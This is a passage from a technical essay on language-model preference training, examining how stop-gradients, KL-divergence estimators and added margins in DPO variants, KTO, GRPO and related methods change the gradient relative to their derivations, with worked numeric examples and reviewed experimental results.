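At $\alpha=1$, TDPO2's update is TDPO1's plus a forward-KL penalty on the chosen response, weighted by $\sigma(-u+\delta)$. The penalty is reasonable, but the update is usually not the gradient of any function, because the weight depends on $D(y_w)$ and the bracketed term it multiplies does not. If $\alpha$ differs from 1, the loss value changes too, and the derivation no longer identifies even the minimizer.

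The earlier example with two responses shows the size of the effect. The reference policy gives $a$ a probability of 0.2, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$. If each response is a single token, both start from the same prefix, so $\delta$ is zero and TDPO1 is identical to DPO. TDPO2 has the same value as well, for every $\alpha$, but its update comes to rest elsewhere:

| Loss | Final probability of $a$, 73/27 labels | Final probability of $a$, every label favours $a$ |
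|---|---|---|
| DPO and TDPO1 | 0.65 | approaching 1 |
| TDPO2, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.50 | approaching 1 |
| TDPO2, $\alpha=1$ | 0.43 | approaching 1 |
| TDPO2, $\alpha=2$ | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| TDPO2, $\alpha=5$ | 0.28 | 0.40 |

When preference labels are mixed, the stop-gradient keeps the policy closer to the reference model than is optimal under the objective. When all the labels agree, a large $\alpha$ limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, which DPO's loss does not do. This limit may be useful, but the derivation doesn't predict it.

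### The TDPO results and later runs

In 2024 Zeng and colleagues trained the small open model Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with human preferences. They measured accuracy by comparing generated responses with the chosen responses in the test set, and diversity by the entropy of 25 sampled responses.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a forward-KL penalty | 54.71 | 4.708 |
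| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2, $\alpha=0.5$ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

Nearly all the gain in diversity comes with TDPO1, which has no stop-gradient. The gain in accuracy comes with TDPO2, which adds the stop-gradient and changes $\alpha$ at the same time. Halving the KL difference through $\alpha$ might have raised accuracy on its own.

The only runs that help to separate the two used GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Zeng and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, and the run at $\alpha=1$ differs from TDPO1 only in the stop-gradient. They plot reward against divergence and conclude that TDPO2 improves on TDPO1, which improves on DPO. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the reward hard to raise, as expected from the table of resting points.

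*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas et al., 2024), which shares an author with the TDPO paper, reran both versions and did not find the same ordering. On IMDb, with the same base model and $\alpha=0.7$, TDPO2 drifted slightly further than TDPO1 and did not reach higher rewards. *SparsePO* also trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic HH, with $\alpha=0.5$, and tested it on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. DPO averaged 5.74, TDPO1 5.71 and TDPO2 5.32, all below the model's 7.22 before preference training. These benchmarks don't measure agreement with annotators, so the result doesn't contradict the 67.33.

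Their programming experiment shows more directly whether training worked, since a program either passes its tests or fails. They trained StarCoder-1B on pairs of passing and failing programs and tuned $\beta$ separately for each method.

| Share of sampled programs that pass (%) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.22 | 17.83 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 21.36 |
| TDPO1 | 14.46 | 21.58 |
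| TDPO2 | 13.30 | 19.93 |

On both benchmarks, TDPO2 scores between the untrained model and TDPO1. An extra pull towards the reference would produce this pattern, but TDPO2 drifted further from the reference in the IMDb runs, which doesn't fit that explanation.

*TIS-DPO* (2024) compares methods on two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred TDPO's responses to DPO's in 51% to 53% of comparisons, but the paper doesn't say which version of TDPO it tested. The paper's proposed method weights individual tokens and has its own KL difference. Removing that difference lowered the share of safe responses from 96.7% to 95.3%, a small effect that the paper likens to that of $\delta$ in TDPO1.

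In the loss formulas of both *TIS-DPO* and *SparsePO*, the KL difference has the opposite sign to Zeng and colleagues' $\delta$, and the divergence runs from the policy to the reference. The appendix of *SparsePO* contains the step that introduces the change. An average over the reference policy equals minus a forward KL divergence, but the next line replaces it with plus a reverse KL divergence. Minimizing the resulting loss lowers the divergence on chosen responses and raises it on rejected ones, whereas TDPO1 does the reverse. The change affects the two papers' own methods and not necessarily their TDPO baselines, but it makes the ablation in *TIS-DPO* weak evidence about TDPO's term. No later run reproduces a gain of seven points, and none tests the stop-gradient separately.

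### KTO's reference point

KTO trains on single responses that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, modelled it on prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Let $r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and let the reference point $z_0$ be the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. The loss is

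$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big)\ \text{(desirable)},\qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big)\ \text{(undesirable)},$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues detach $z_0$ "for more stable training" and say that it exists only to control where the loss levels off.

The KTO paper also offers an intuition for why the method works: if the model raises the reward of a desirable response bluntly, the KL divergence rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn exactly what makes the response good. This holds for the value of the loss, but the update contains no gradient of the KL term $z_0$, so it does not favour improvements that leave the divergence unchanged.

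The value of $z_0$ does change the weight on each example, which is largest where $r=z_0$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a desirable response has $r=30$. If policy drift raises $z_0$ from 0 to 20, the response's weight, leaving out the constants $\beta$ and $\lambda_D$, rises from 0.045 to 0.197, so training increases its probability more strongly. For an undesirable response with $r=-30$, the same drift reduces the weight from 0.045 to 0.007.

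Detaching $z_0$ avoids two specific problems, which justify it better than a general wish for stability. First, if gradients flowed through $z_0$, desirable examples would pull the policy towards the reference, but undesirable ones would push it away, because their loss falls as $z_0$ grows. Second, differentiating the estimate of $z_0$ would train the model on the probabilities of mismatched answers. Sampling from the policy is slow, so the code estimates $z_0$ by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative result with zero.

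When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point while training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on two other benchmarks changed little. These results support having a reference point, but they don't show whether it should be detached, because no run differentiated through $z_0$. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which adapts KTO to diffusion language models, also treats $z_0$ as a stop-gradient term.

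### AdaDPO's detached coefficient

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, object to how DPO treats the chosen and rejected responses. If the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the chosen response's probability is a fifth the size of the derivative with respect to the rejected one's. They regard this as a fault that teaches models to avoid bad answers instead of producing good ones. As they acknowledge, the derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are equal in size, so the imbalance depends on the choice of variable.

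Write $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the ratios of policy to reference probability. AdaDPO keeps $\beta$ on the rejected response and puts $\beta\,\text{sg}(\rho_w/\rho_l)$ on the chosen one. With $m$ for the new margin, the gradient for one pair simplifies to

$$-\sigma(-m)\,\frac{\beta}{\rho_l}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\rho_w-\nabla_\theta\rho_l\big).$$

The two ratios now enter the update symmetrically. Without the stop-gradient, differentiating the coefficient would add terms that break this symmetry. Equal derivatives were a design goal, though, and don't follow from any objective. The update also no longer converges to the Bradley-Terry optimum. In the two-response example with 73/27 labels, it settles at a probability of 0.57 for $a$, while the optimum is 0.65.

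Chen and colleagues trained another version, which computes the ratio from per-token averages and caps it at a constant $C=2$ to keep training stable. In the example, the cap removes the resting point, and the probability of $a$ approaches 1 even though 27% of the labels favour $b$. As $b$ becomes rare, the labels favouring $b$ lose influence on training faster than the labels favouring $a$.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and AdaDPO, trying 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 queries, AdaDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations. The best settings reached 48.3% for AdaDPO and 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical queries, DPO scored 42.9% and AdaDPO 41.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

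The ablation of the cap, at $\beta=0.01$, is harder to square with the theory:

| Cap $C$ | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.7 | 37.3 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 42.7 |
| 2.5 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 34.8 |

A higher cap interferes less with the balance that the derivation requires, but the highest cap gives the worst result. Chen and colleagues call performance robust for caps between 1.5 and 2.5, but the length-controlled win rate varies by 3.7 points across that range, about twice AdaDPO's advantage over DPO at the best settings. They used one base model and one dataset, and did not report a run in which gradients flowed through the coefficient.

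### An unchanged minimizer and unproved convergence

The clearest account of what a stop-gradient preserves comes from a neighbouring problem. A process reward model scores the steps of a chain of reasoning, and Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train one using only the knowledge of whether the final answer was right. For each step $t$ the model predicts $p_t$, the probability that the reasoning up to that point contains an error. The prediction for the whole chain is a weighted sum that favours the most suspicious steps:

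$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}.$$

The paper proves that, under a mild assumption about the data and for a small enough temperature $\tau$, the true step labels are essentially the only minimizer of the expected loss. In training, however, the weights are detached. An appendix explains that this leaves the loss value, and therefore its global minimizers, unchanged, but that the theorems do not establish that training with detached weights reaches those minimizers. In the first toy case, $2\,\text{sg}(x)^2-x^2$ also keeps its minimizer, but gradient descent moves away from it.

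Here the altered update is at least sensible. The derivatives of $\hat p$ with and without the stop-gradient are

$$\frac{\partial\hat p}{\partial p_i}\Big|_{\text{sg}}=w_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\hat p}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\tau}\,(\tau+p_i-\hat p).$$

Suppose a chain has its first error at step 2 of 3, and the model predicts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the three steps. At $\tau=0.2$, the full derivative is $-0.06$ for step 2 and 1.12 for step 3, so training on this incorrect chain would lower the prediction for the step that contains the error. With the stop-gradient, the derivatives are 0.11 and 0.79, and both predictions rise. Jia and colleagues describe the full gradient as self-reinforcing because it strengthens an early mistake about where the error lies.

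The detached derivatives can also be derived from a smooth version of the maximum, $\tau\log\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}$, whose gradient is exactly the weights $w_i$. The update on each chain therefore raises this smooth maximum if the answer was wrong and lowers it if the answer was right. This doesn't prove convergence, but when training on a single chain, it rules out the kind of runaway in the toy case. The drawback is that training on a chain with a wrong answer also slightly raises the predictions for the correct steps before the error.

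Jia and colleagues ran the ablation that the preference papers lack, changing only the stop-gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 chains and scored it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. Detaching the weights raised the average F1 score, which combines performance on chains with and without errors, from 62.46 to 64.31. All four parts of the benchmark improved, by between 0.16 and 3.10 points. Another experiment, in which they deliberately corrupted some of the correct chains, gives a rough idea of the noise. With 5%, 10% and 15% of the correct chains corrupted, the average was 62.43, 62.42 and 62.81. The score on the GSM8K part varied more, jumping from 72.77 to 76.42 between 5% and 10%. The average gain from detaching the weights is larger than the differences among those three averages, but the gains on the individual parts could be chance.

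## The KL penalty and its estimators

Training code can omit part of the KL penalty's gradient even without an explicit stop-gradient. The penalty is an average over the policy's responses, which the code estimates from a few samples. Because each sampled response is a fixed string of tokens, automatic differentiation tracks how the parameters change the numbers computed from that string, but not how they change which strings the policy generates.

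The part of the KL penalty that is lost between derivation and training depends on the formula for the estimate and on where the code applies it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO adds a penalty to the reward at every token, whereas GRPO adds an estimate directly to the loss. A formula that keeps the policy near the reference in one place can push it away in the other.

### Three estimates of one divergence

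The usual formulas come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a sample $y$ from the policy, let $v=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. Then

$$\text{K1}=-\log v,\qquad \text{K2}=\tfrac12(\log v)^2,\qquad \text{K3}=v-1-\log v.$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the reverse KL divergence, so its expected value over the policy's samples equals the divergence. Individual values vary widely, however, and are negative whenever the reference gives the sample a higher probability than the policy does. K2 is never negative and varies less, but its expected value differs from the divergence. K3 adds $v-1$ to K1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, because $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,v=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=1$, and it tends to offset K1's variation. K3 is also never negative, because $\log v\le v-1$.

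Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of K1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for K2 and K3, and K2's average was off by 0.2%. With a true divergence of 0.5, the three were about equally noisy, but K2's average was off by 25%. K3 therefore looked like the best choice. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which reduces the noise further by replacing part of the random estimate with an exact average.

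All these figures concern the value of the estimate. The value is enough for plotting the divergence to monitor a run, which Schulman mentions as a common use, but training requires the gradient.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let $K$ be any of the three estimates. Its expected value is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)K(y)$, and both factors depend on the parameters. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[K]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta K\big]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}.$$

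The first part of the gradient comes from the change in the estimate for a given sample, and the second from the change in how often that sample appears. Adding $K$ to the loss and differentiating it produces only the first part. Subtracting $K$ from the reward produces only the second, because a policy gradient treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. If $K$ has the right average, the two parts sum to the true gradient, but either part alone can be wrong.

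For K1, $\nabla_\theta K$ equals $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero over samples from the policy, so the whole expected gradient comes from the second part, $K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. K1 therefore works when it is placed in the reward, but adds only noise to the gradient when it is placed in the loss.

Differentiating K3 gives $\nabla_\theta K=(1-v)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Averaged over the policy, the term with the 1 is zero, and the factor $v$ turns the rest into an average over the reference. The result is $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, the gradient of the forward KL divergence. If K3 is placed in the reward instead, it gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

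K2 is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, but its gradient, $\nabla_\theta K=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, averages to exactly the reverse-KL gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results for estimates placed in the loss.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the error to open-source projects and to GRPO's published pseudocode. They also point out that K3's effect is accidental. The estimate $-\log v+c\,(v-1)$ has the right average for any constant $c$, and Schulman chose $c=1$ only to reduce noise. In the loss, its average gradient is $c$ times the forward-KL gradient, so all the restraint on the policy comes from the noise-reduction term $c\,(v-1)$, and a negative $c$ would push the policy away from the reference.

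### One token with two choices

Suppose the policy chooses between tokens $a$ and $b$. It gives $a$ the probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the trainable logit, and the reference gives each token 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for $a$ and $-p$ for $b$. At $p=0.9$:

| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Derivative of log-probability | 0.1 | −0.9 |
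| K1 | 0.588 | −1.609 |
| K2 | 0.173 | 1.295 |
| K3 | 0.143 | 2.391 |

The true gradient is $0.9\times0.588\times0.1+0.1\times(-1.609)\times(-0.9)=0.198$. It is positive, so a descent step lowers $z$ and brings the policy back towards the reference. The same arithmetic for each placement gives:

| Penalty | Gradient at $p=0.9$ | Gradient at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.198 | 0.097 |
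| K1 in the reward | 0.198 | 0.097 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.198 | 0.097 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | −0.003 |

Using K3 in the reward gives the penalty on $b$ the wrong sign. The policy chooses $b$ less often than the reference does, and K1 corrects this because its penalty of −1.609 acts as a bonus for choosing $b$. K3 can't be negative, so it replaces the bonus with a penalty of 2.391, which makes $b$ even rarer. This push doesn't fade as the policy moves further from the reference. At $p=0.999$, $b$ comes up once in a thousand samples with a penalty of 493, and the average gradient is −0.49. For a single token, this update minimizes the reverse KL minus the forward KL, which falls without limit as the policy drives a token's probability towards zero.

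When K3 is used in the loss, its gradient has the right sign but the wrong size. At $p=0.6$ the gradient is less than 3% too large, and at $p=0.9$ it is twice as large as it should be. Close to the reference, the forward and reverse divergences are nearly the same function, so it hardly matters which one the code minimizes.

Further away it matters a great deal. With a reward in the objective and the forward KL as the penalty, the optimal policy is no longer $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Tang and Munos give it as

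$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Take the earlier two-response example, in which the reference gives $a$ a probability of 0.2 and the rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta=0.5$ the two optima almost coincide, at 0.649 for the reverse KL and 0.653 for the forward KL. At $\beta=0.1$ the reverse-KL optimum gives the worse response a probability of 0.018%, and the forward-KL optimum gives it 7.8%. In simulations with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that K3 in the loss did lead to the forward-KL optimum and not to the intended one.

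### Over a whole response

For a multi-token response, the reverse KL is the expected sum of the divergences at each position, along prefixes sampled from the policy. When the penalty is in the loss, each divergence is differentiated with its prefix held fixed. The total gradient therefore omits how early tokens affect later prefixes, even if the gradient at each position is right.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the policy and reference both choose the first token, $a$ or $b$, with equal probability. After $a$, the policy gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5, so the KL divergence there is 0.368. After $b$, the policy and reference agree. Making $a$ less likely would therefore lower the divergence of the whole response, and the true gradient with respect to the logit of $a$ is $0.25\times0.368=0.092$. A KL penalty in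 the loss gives a gradient of 0 for this logit, because the policy and reference already match at the first position.

The loss-side update also fails the cross-derivative test of Nota and Thomas. The update to the second token's logit depends on how often $a$ comes first, and therefore on the first logit, but the update to the first logit doesn't depend on the second, so the update isn't the gradient of any function of the parameters. When the penalty is in the reward, its sum over the whole response multiplies each token's gradient, so later divergences count. The sum can omit the terms for earlier tokens, which add only noise.

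Tang and Munos measured the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only loss. The two models start far apart, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the gradient for the whole response reduced it faster, especially after noise reduction. When they trained the 8B model for reward on mathematics problems with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$), K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient reached similar rewards at similar divergences. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy had stayed too close to the reference for the direction of the divergence to matter.

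### Four configurations on mathematics problems

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give the fullest experimental comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with a reward for a correct final answer. For each update, they sampled five new responses per problem from the current policy. A response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They tested K1 and K3, each placed either in the reward or in the loss, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

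| Configuration | Average gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL of the whole response | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$, on both models |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, lower scores |

Using K1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. But on Llama, training was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. On Qwen, it was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption disagree about whether it was stable at 0.1. Shah and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from the K1 term's noise, which averages zero but grows with $\beta$.

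They compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging 32 samples per question over three training seeds. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss by a relative 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. K1 in the reward therefore scored higher in both domains for both models, but the data don't support a general rule that a correct gradient helps most outside the training domain.

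The comparison also changes several things at once. K1 in the reward targets the reverse KL instead of the forward KL, accounts for later tokens, and at the same $\beta$ can pull much less strongly on a token where the policy has become confident. Lower $\beta$ gave better scores in both configurations, and the lowest value Shah and colleagues tried in these runs was 0.05. Some of the gain may therefore come from weakening the penalty rather than correcting it.

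Shah and colleagues narrowed this down by training Qwen for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$ with the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores both parts of the gradient. For K3, this adds the reward term, which wrecked training when used alone, to the loss term, which was stable. In the binary example, the two contributions are 0.400 and −0.202, which sum to the correct 0.198. K3 in both places beat K3 in the loss alone on every evaluation task and scored highest of all the configurations on the science questions, while K1 in the reward scored highest on mathematics. The two K3 runs still differ in the strength of the penalty, but they use the same estimator, so a correct gradient is now the more likely explanation.

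### Why the biased version trains stably

Shah and colleagues warn that following an update that is not the gradient of any function risks instability. K3 in the loss is such an update over whole responses, but it was stable in all their runs on fresh samples. At each position, however, it does follow the gradient of a divergence, which is smallest when the policy and reference agree. Its gradient also stays large where the true gradient fades. At $p=0.999$ in the binary example, the true gradient is 0.007 and K3's is 0.499. K3 therefore pushes back strongly when a policy has nearly stopped using a token, which may help prevent collapse but may also hold back a policy that is confident for good reason.

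Measurements on Qwen fit the first half of this account. With K3 in the loss, the forward KL stayed lower and the policy's choices more varied than with K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

K3 in the loss can give single samples very large gradient weights, which the average does not show. If the policy gives a token a thousandth of the reference's probability and then samples it, K3 multiplies the token's gradient by −999, while the correct multiplier is the log-ratio, −6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes such unbounded weights as a source of noisy updates that accumulate and make training unstable. A run of a few hundred steps on a 7-billion-parameter model may be too short to show this instability.

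### Stale samples and an importance weight

The discussion so far has assumed that samples come from the current policy. In GRPO they come from the old policy, and the KL term has no importance ratio to correct for the difference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a second error.

In the binary example, suppose the current policy is at 0.9 but the samples come from an older policy at 0.8. Token $b$ now appears in 20% of samples instead of 10%, and K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.756, nearly four times the true 0.198. The gradient from K1 in the loss no longer averages zero but −0.1, which pushes the policy further from both the old policy and the reference. This happens because minimizing K1 on fixed samples lowers the probability of the sampled tokens. This fits what Shah and colleagues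 observed, that K1 in the loss became less stable when they took several updates per batch.

The remedy is to multiply K3 by the importance ratio $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ at each token and let the gradient flow through the ratio as well:

$$\nabla_\theta(w\,\text{K3})=w\,\big(\text{K3}+1-v\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=w\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

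The terms in $v$ cancel, which removes the unbounded weights. The gradient is correct at each token even if the samples are stale. The correction also matters when they are fresh, because $w$ then equals 1 but its derivative supplies the missing second part of the gradient. Detaching $w$ would therefore leave the correction with no effect on fresh samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses this corrected estimator and attributes stable convergence to it, although it also introduces other changes meant to stabilize training, such as leaving out stale responses with negative advantages.

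What remains after the cancellation is K2's gradient times $w$. K3's noise reduction affects only the value and doesn't survive in the update. Another repair accepts this openly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, describe a combination from the training library verl,

$$\text{K2}-\text{sg}(\text{K2})+\text{sg}(\text{K3}),$$

which has the value of K3 and the gradient of K2. The logged number is then a good estimate of the divergence, and on fresh samples the update is the correct one for each token. The combination has no importance ratio, so stale samples bias it again.

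Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL divergence as a choice and derive a correct loss for each direction. Tang and Munos argue that the forward KL in existing code is a bug rather than a deliberate choice. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can deliberately choose the forward KL and estimate it correctly.

On Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues' two forward-KL losses reached best accuracies of 61.8% and 59.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 52.6% and 57.8% for their reverse-KL losses. On AIME 2025 the reverse-KL losses did better, reaching 49.4% and 52.1% compared with 48.7% and 50.3%. The reference model is a recent copy of the policy that is updated regularly, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between those updates but not its total distance from the starting model. GRPO reached 44.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.6% on AIME 2025, but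 Zhang and colleagues also changed the clipping and the selection of problems, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weight.

### Restoring the later tokens

None of these repairs to the loss accounts for later tokens. Moving K1 into the reward would account for them, but Yao and colleagues found that GRPO training then collapsed on all three models they tried. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which applies to the penalty as well as the reward and so changes the objective. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct and their KL penalties are 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.016. The rewards differ by only a few thousandths, but after normalization the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Doubling $\beta$ would leave them unchanged. Shah and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why K1 in the reward worked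 for them.

Yao and colleagues therefore compute GRPO's advantage from the correctness reward alone and subtract the penalty afterwards. Each token's advantage falls by $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. They call the method FRPO. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts was:

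| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO wins on all six benchmarks with the largest model. With the 4B model, it wins on two and loses on four to the penalty that, according to FRPO's derivation, is missing a term. The penalty does omit that term, but the practical value of including it evidently depends on the model or the settings.

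### Training without a penalty

Compared with no penalty, the ordinary penalty in the loss raised all six of the table's scores for the 4B model and lowered all six for the 30B model.

The penalty originally guarded against flaws in a reward network, and a program that checks mathematical answers doesn't have those flaws. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, omits the penalty to allow more exploration and to save memory, since training no longer has to load the reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength differs between domains and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did better than every run with one, all of which used $\beta=0.1$.

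Dropping the penalty removes the gap between derivation and code, but it also removes a safeguard against instability. Shah and colleagues observed this in asynchronous training, a common arrangement in which generation and updates run in parallel and the samples lag behind the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with $\beta=0.005$, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. In both cases, training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Although none of the four penalties has a correct gradient for whole responses under these conditions, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss on every task used to evaluate the Qwen2.5-7B models.

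## Added coefficients, margins and likelihood terms

In DPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy appears only as $\beta$, which multiplies the log-ratios, and there is no KL term to estimate from samples. Developers have since added other hyperparameters to the loss, such as a margin inside the sigmoid or a weight on an extra term. These are all numbers in a configuration file, so it is easy to tune them as if they had the same effect.

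### Three kinds of coefficient

In the derivation, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and doubling it halves the gap between the optimal log-ratios. In the earlier two-response example with 73/27 labels, the optimal probability of $a$ is 0.40 at $\beta=1$, 0.65 at $\beta=0.5$ and above 0.999 at $\beta=0.1$.

$\beta$ acts as the KL strength in DPO only when labels disagree. With unanimous labels, it affects only how fast the gradient fades. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive the optimal policy with $\beta$ as the KL strength, then argue that in DPO it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. Both are true, because the sizes determine where the gradients from conflicting labels cancel.

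Other changes to the loss leave $\beta$ as only a temperature. SimPO, for example, drops the reference policy and scores a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token. The coefficient still controls how strongly a gap in average log-probability affects the predicted preference probability, but it no longer weights a KL penalty for moving away from a starting model.

The weight on an added term is meaningful only relative to the other weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to combine DPO with a likelihood term in the training library TRL, with a weight of 1.0 on each loss. Under plain gradient descent, doubling both weights is the same as doubling the learning rate, but doubling only one changes the solution that training converges to.

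### Margins and label smoothing

A margin $\gamma$ changes the loss for a pair from $-\log\sigma(u)$ to $-\log\sigma(u-\gamma)$, so the chosen response has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. People often present the margin as a way to separate good responses from bad ones more firmly, but it also changes what the loss estimates.

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $u$ now be the fitted reward of $a$ minus that of $b$. The average loss is

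$$-0.9\log\sigma(u-\gamma)-0.1\log\sigma(-u-\gamma),$$

and it is smallest where $0.9\,\sigma(\gamma-u)=0.1\,\sigma(\gamma+u)$. Without a margin the solution is $u=\log 9=2.20$, the true Bradley-Terry gap. With $\gamma=1$ it is 3.10, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 96%. The gap grows by slightly less than 1 because the minority's labels carry the same margin in the opposite direction.

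Label smoothing does the reverse. It replaces the loss with $-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$, as if each recorded label had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

| Share preferring $a$ | Fitted gap, plain loss | With $\gamma=1$ | With $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 1.52 |
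| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 2.11 |

The margin adds nothing to a tie and almost its full value to a near-unanimous pair. No single change to $\beta$ can undo this, because the ratio between the second and third columns varies by row.

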